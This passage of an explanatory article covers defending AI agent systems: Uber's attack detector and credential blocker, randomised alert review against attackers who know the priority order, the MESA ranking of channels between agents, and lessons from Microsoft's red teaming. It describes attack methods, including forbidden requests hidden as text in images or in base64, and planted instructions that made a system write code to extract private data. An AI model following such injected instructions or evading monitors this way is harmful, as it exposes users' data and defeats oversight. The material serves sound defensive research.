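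The second stage needs information about the company's tools to work well. The system found 66.7% of attacks, but only 57.1% without the tools' source code and 58.5% without the catalogue of known attacks. Removing the company's security rules made almost no difference. A small firm that bought the same two models but had no catalogue of known attacks should therefore expect worse results.

### What happened in daily use

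In Uber's daily operations, 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false, 34% were real problems, and 17% came from authorised tests, mostly by the company's own security staff. Many of the false alerts concerned long, complicated sessions, such as an agent working through a large codebase.

A detector can do very well in a test and still produce mostly false alerts in real use, because real problems are much rarer there. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily sessions contain a real problem, and a detector finds 7 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. It raises 7 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 59% of its alerts are false. In a test with 260 harmless tasks, the same detector would probably raise no false alerts.

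Uber has not published the number of alerts or an estimate of how many attacks its system missed in use. The real problems the system found were mostly passwords and access keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company through their agents. It found hundreds of these, of 26 kinds, which is useful but only weak evidence of how well it catches a deliberate attack.

Analysts soon received more alerts about credentials than they could review, and a password had often left the company by the time anyone read the alert. Uber had the owners change the exposed credentials and then added an automatic block to Cursor and Claude Code. A small program scans each prompt before the tool sends it and blocks any prompt that contains a likely credential. The program relies on fixed patterns and a measure of how random a piece of text looks, without using a language model.

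It flagged 212 different credentials, of which 206 were real. That precision of 97.2% is high enough for it to act without a second stage or a human reviewer. Precision doesn't measure how many credentials it missed, and the method works only because access keys have a recognisable form. An equally simple block would not stop prompt injection, which has no such form.

### Why a fixed order of alerts helps attackers

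If a security team gets more alerts than it can read and starts with the most severe, an attacker who knows the order can choose an attack whose alerts rank too low for anyone to read.

Suppose the shop gets 100 alerts a day about refunds and 100 about emails, and its staff can read 100 in total. Each attack raises one alert, and an unnoticed attack costs the shop £10,000 through refunds or £5,000 through emails. If staff always read the refund alerts first, an attacker can use email and cost the shop £5,000 every time. If they instead read a random two-thirds of the refund alerts and a random third of the email alerts, they still read about 100 a day, but they might catch either attack, and the expected loss from each is about £3,300.

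*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models this as a security game played over many rounds. In each round, the attacker has the resources for only some attacks, and the defender has time to read only some alerts. The attacker sees every alert and knows the defender's rule for choosing among them, but the choice is random, so the attacker doesn't know which alerts the defender will read. An attack succeeds if the defender reads none of the alerts it caused.

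If there are *N* alerts of one type, the attack caused *S* of them, and staff read *m* at random, the chance that they miss the attack is approximately

(1 − *m*/*N*)^*S*,

as long as *S* is small compared with *N*. With 1,000 alerts and time to read 100, an attack that causes one alert escapes 90% of the time, while one that causes ten escapes only 35% of the time. Reading a tenth of the alerts is therefore a reasonable defence against noisy attacks and a poor one against quiet ones.

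There are too many possible rules to compare, so the researchers used trial and error to train one neural network to find the best attack on the current defence and another to find the best defence against the current attacks. The program added both results to its lists and calculated the best random mixture for each side. It repeated the whole process until neither side could gain much, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

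The researchers first applied the method to Suricata, an open-source program that detects attacks on computer networks. In their simulation, harmless traffic caused about 92,000 alerts every half hour, of which the defender could read between 500 and 1,500. The learned rule did about 50% better than dividing the defender's time equally among the types of alert. Equal division did much better than following Suricata's own priorities. In a second simulation, of credit card fraud alerts, the learned rule usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%.

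A defense planned for a clever attacker can do worse against a simple one. In the fraud simulation, an older method did 8% to 13% better than the learned rule when the attacker just chose the attacks with the highest immediate gain. This matters because the attackers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied mostly used simple tricks. But the older method did much worse once the attacker adapted to it, so the learned rule is the safer choice for a target that skilled attackers want.

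Both simulations make the defender's job easier than it is in practice. Tong and colleagues assumed that anyone who reads an alert recognises the attack behind it, and they left out attacks that cause no alert. They also had to know which alerts each attack tends to cause. A team can learn this for network attacks by replaying old ones, but an attacker may be able to change which alerts a prompt injection sets off by rewording it.

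Later work has covered only ordinary security alerts. *SAC-AP* (2022) uses the same game with a different learning algorithm. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) finds that an alert's value to the defender depends almost entirely on how well it detects the attacker's actions. The total number of alerts hardly matters to the attacker unless it far exceeds the number of true alerts. If this also holds for agents, a team would gain more from improving its alerts than from adding more.

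A security team can easily use part of the method without neural networks. It should always read the kinds of alert that harmless activity never causes, as the researchers' system does. The team can still rank the rest by severity, but reserve part of each day for alerts chosen at random from lower in the ranking.

### Ranking the messages between agents

A team can also save effort by checking only some of the places an attack could pass through, which is useful when several agents work together. The shop might split its refund agent into five: one talks to the customer, one looks up orders, one checks the returns policy, one makes payments, and a supervisor decides whether to give the refund. A false message from the order agent could lead the supervisor to approve a bad refund. The shop could run a detector on every message, but that would slow the system down and block some harmless messages.

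Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, propose a way to rank the channels between agents by how much harm a false message could do. The ranking needs no record of past attacks. It combines eight measures:

- Three concern the channel's place in the network. They record how many of the shortest routes between agents use it, whether there is a short way around it, and whether there is any way around it at all.
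- Three concern the agents at its two ends. A channel counts as less risky if they have many other connections, because they then have more chances to notice a false message.
- Two come from running the system on ordinary tasks. The researchers first cut the channel, then restore it but replace its messages with empty filler, and each time record how much the system's accuracy falls.

The researchers rank all channels on each of the eight measures and average the ranks with equal weight. Weights learned from attack results did no better on new systems.

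To test the ranking, they built a customer service system with five roles much like the shop's. It decided 20 invented cases about refunds, exchanges and repairs. They replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible false information and counted how often a correct decision became wrong. The table shows the share of these successful attacks that came through each method's top 10% of channels.

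| Method | Successful attacks covered |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.5% |
| The six measures of the network alone | 16.9% |
| All eight measures | 33.9% |
| Ranking made with hindsight, from the attack results | 39.6% |

Choosing channels at random covers more than 10% because the systems are small, and one channel is a quarter of a four-channel system. The full ranking comes close to the best possible result. Nearly all of its advantage over random choice comes from the two measures that require running the system, so a team that ranked channels from a diagram alone would do little better than chance.

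### From a good ranking to a working defence

A detector on the right channel still has to recognise an attack to stop it. The researchers' detector compares each message with the other evidence available to the receiving agent. If the message seems unsupported, the system replaces it with a neutral placeholder and continues.

| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Detector runs |
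|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% in the ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| 20% at random | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Checking the top fifth of the channels prevented almost as many attacks as checking all of them, ran the detector less than a quarter as often, and made fewer mistakes on ordinary cases. But the detector missed about two-thirds of attacks even when it checked every channel, so a better detector would help more than a better ranking. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only ten combinations of model and layout. The 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks prevented is 21% to 44% for the ranked channels and about 0% to 29% for the random ones.

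The ranking is much less useful when agents can check each other's information. In a software development system where every agent received the same specification, the ranking covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than random choice did. In customer service, by contrast, the order agent may be the only one that has the date a customer bought a kettle, so the other agents can't check it.

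In customer service, about 35% of attacks succeeded when the agents formed a chain, compared with about 10% when every agent could talk to every other. The shop could instead let the supervisor look up the order itself, so that one false message would no longer be enough for an attack to succeed. But giving more agents access to customer records would conflict with least privilege.

A highly ranked channel may be hard for an attacker to reach. Some of the most damaging channels ran between internal agents, where an attacker would first have to take over an agent or intercept its messages. Attacks through the customer's own messages or through records that customers can influence succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. Records were more dangerous because the other agents treated them as facts. When the attacker could use only channels that were realistic to reach, protecting the highest-ranked of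 these cut the success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in a system built around a central agent, but made no difference in three other layouts.

### When attackers know which channels are protected

The ranking has the same weakness as a fixed order of alerts. Li, Domico and colleagues let a defender protect two channels and an attacker corrupt three. The table shows the attacker's average success rate in three layouts with few connections. When the defender chose at random, the better-informed attacker knew the rule for choosing but not which channels the defender had picked.

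| Channels protected | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker also knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Any two at random | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |

Always protecting the top two channels works best against an attacker who doesn't know about the policy. An attacker who knows about it uses the channels ranked just below those two, and in the worst case succeeds 97% of the time. Choosing which channels to protect at random from the top four works slightly less well against the uninformed attacker but better against the informed one, who still succeeds almost half the time.

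Attackers can also use the ranking to choose targets. When they used it to pick two channels to corrupt, they succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% when they picked at random. The advantage disappeared when they corrupted five channels, which in the smallest systems meant all of them. The researchers advise treating the ranking as sensitive, but an insider who knows the layout and can run a copy of the system could still recalculate it.

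### Choosing which systems to attack first

Detectors monitor running systems for attacks. In red teaming, a company authorizes attacks on its own system, usually before release. Testing every system thoroughly would take too many hours, so red teams also have to choose which ones to test.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the mix as 45% applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants). The paper doesn't explain how the team chose these products, so they serve as examples and can't be used to estimate what share of Microsoft's products had serious flaws.

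The researchers choose what to try on a given product by starting with the harm an attack could cause and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. They find the likely harms by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model is far riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write stories.

Testers can also skip attacks that a system isn't capable enough to fall for. Large models can often read instructions written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so an attacker may use it to hide a forbidden request. If a small model can't understand the code, testing it for this attack would waste time. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones also followed instructions better, which can make them easier to talk into breaking their rules.

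The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones. One model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same request appeared as text on an image. In another operation, the testers learned which internal functions a system had by asking questions in a less common language. They then used planted instructions to make the system write a program that called those functions, and ran it to extract private data. Testing the model alone would have missed most of these steps.

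It would also have missed a flaw in an application that used AI to process videos and contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could reach the company's internal network by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated the tool and cut it off from the network. A team that chooses targets only by how advanced their models are could easily overlook such a system.

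Microsoft's team could not keep up with testing by hand as the number of products grew, so it built PyRIT, a free program that generates variations of an attack, sends them and scores the answers. Automation also lets the team repeat an attack, which matters because a model may answer the same request differently each time. People still choose the targets, invent new kinds of attack and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine, where Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models unreliable as graders.

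### What a clean record means

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed how companies and researchers use the term "red teaming" and found little agreement on what it covers. They warn that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little. Microsoft calls red teaming only the first step, after which it measures and manages the risks it has found.

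A test that finds no flaw is evidence that there isn't one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test is to find a flaw. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work. If the shop believes that half of its agents have a serious flaw, and a test finds such a flaw 80% of the time, then a clean test lowers the chance that an agent has one from 50% to about 17%. For an untested agent, the chance stays at 50% however long the agent has run without a complaint, unless somebody would probably have noticed an attack.

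The shop can learn something about its untested systems from the tested ones, as long as it chose those at random. If it tests 20 of its 200 systems thoroughly and finds no serious flaw, it can be 95% confident that no more than 26 of the other 180 have a serious flaw that the same test would find. Testing the 20 most dangerous systems instead is a good use of time, but the shop can't then make this calculation, because developers may have built the other systems differently or with more or less care. Any flaws found in those 20 give the team a reason to check systems that share the same model, connector or login, but can't be used to estimate how common flaws are in the rest.

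The shop could combine the two approaches by testing its 15 top-tier systems and 5 chosen at random from the other 185. Finding no serious flaws in those five would prove little, since all five would pass about one time in six even if 30% of the 185 had a serious flaw. The shop would learn more from finding one, particularly if the flaw gave an attacker access that the inventory did not list. It would then have to check whether it had put other systems in the wrong tier for the same reason.
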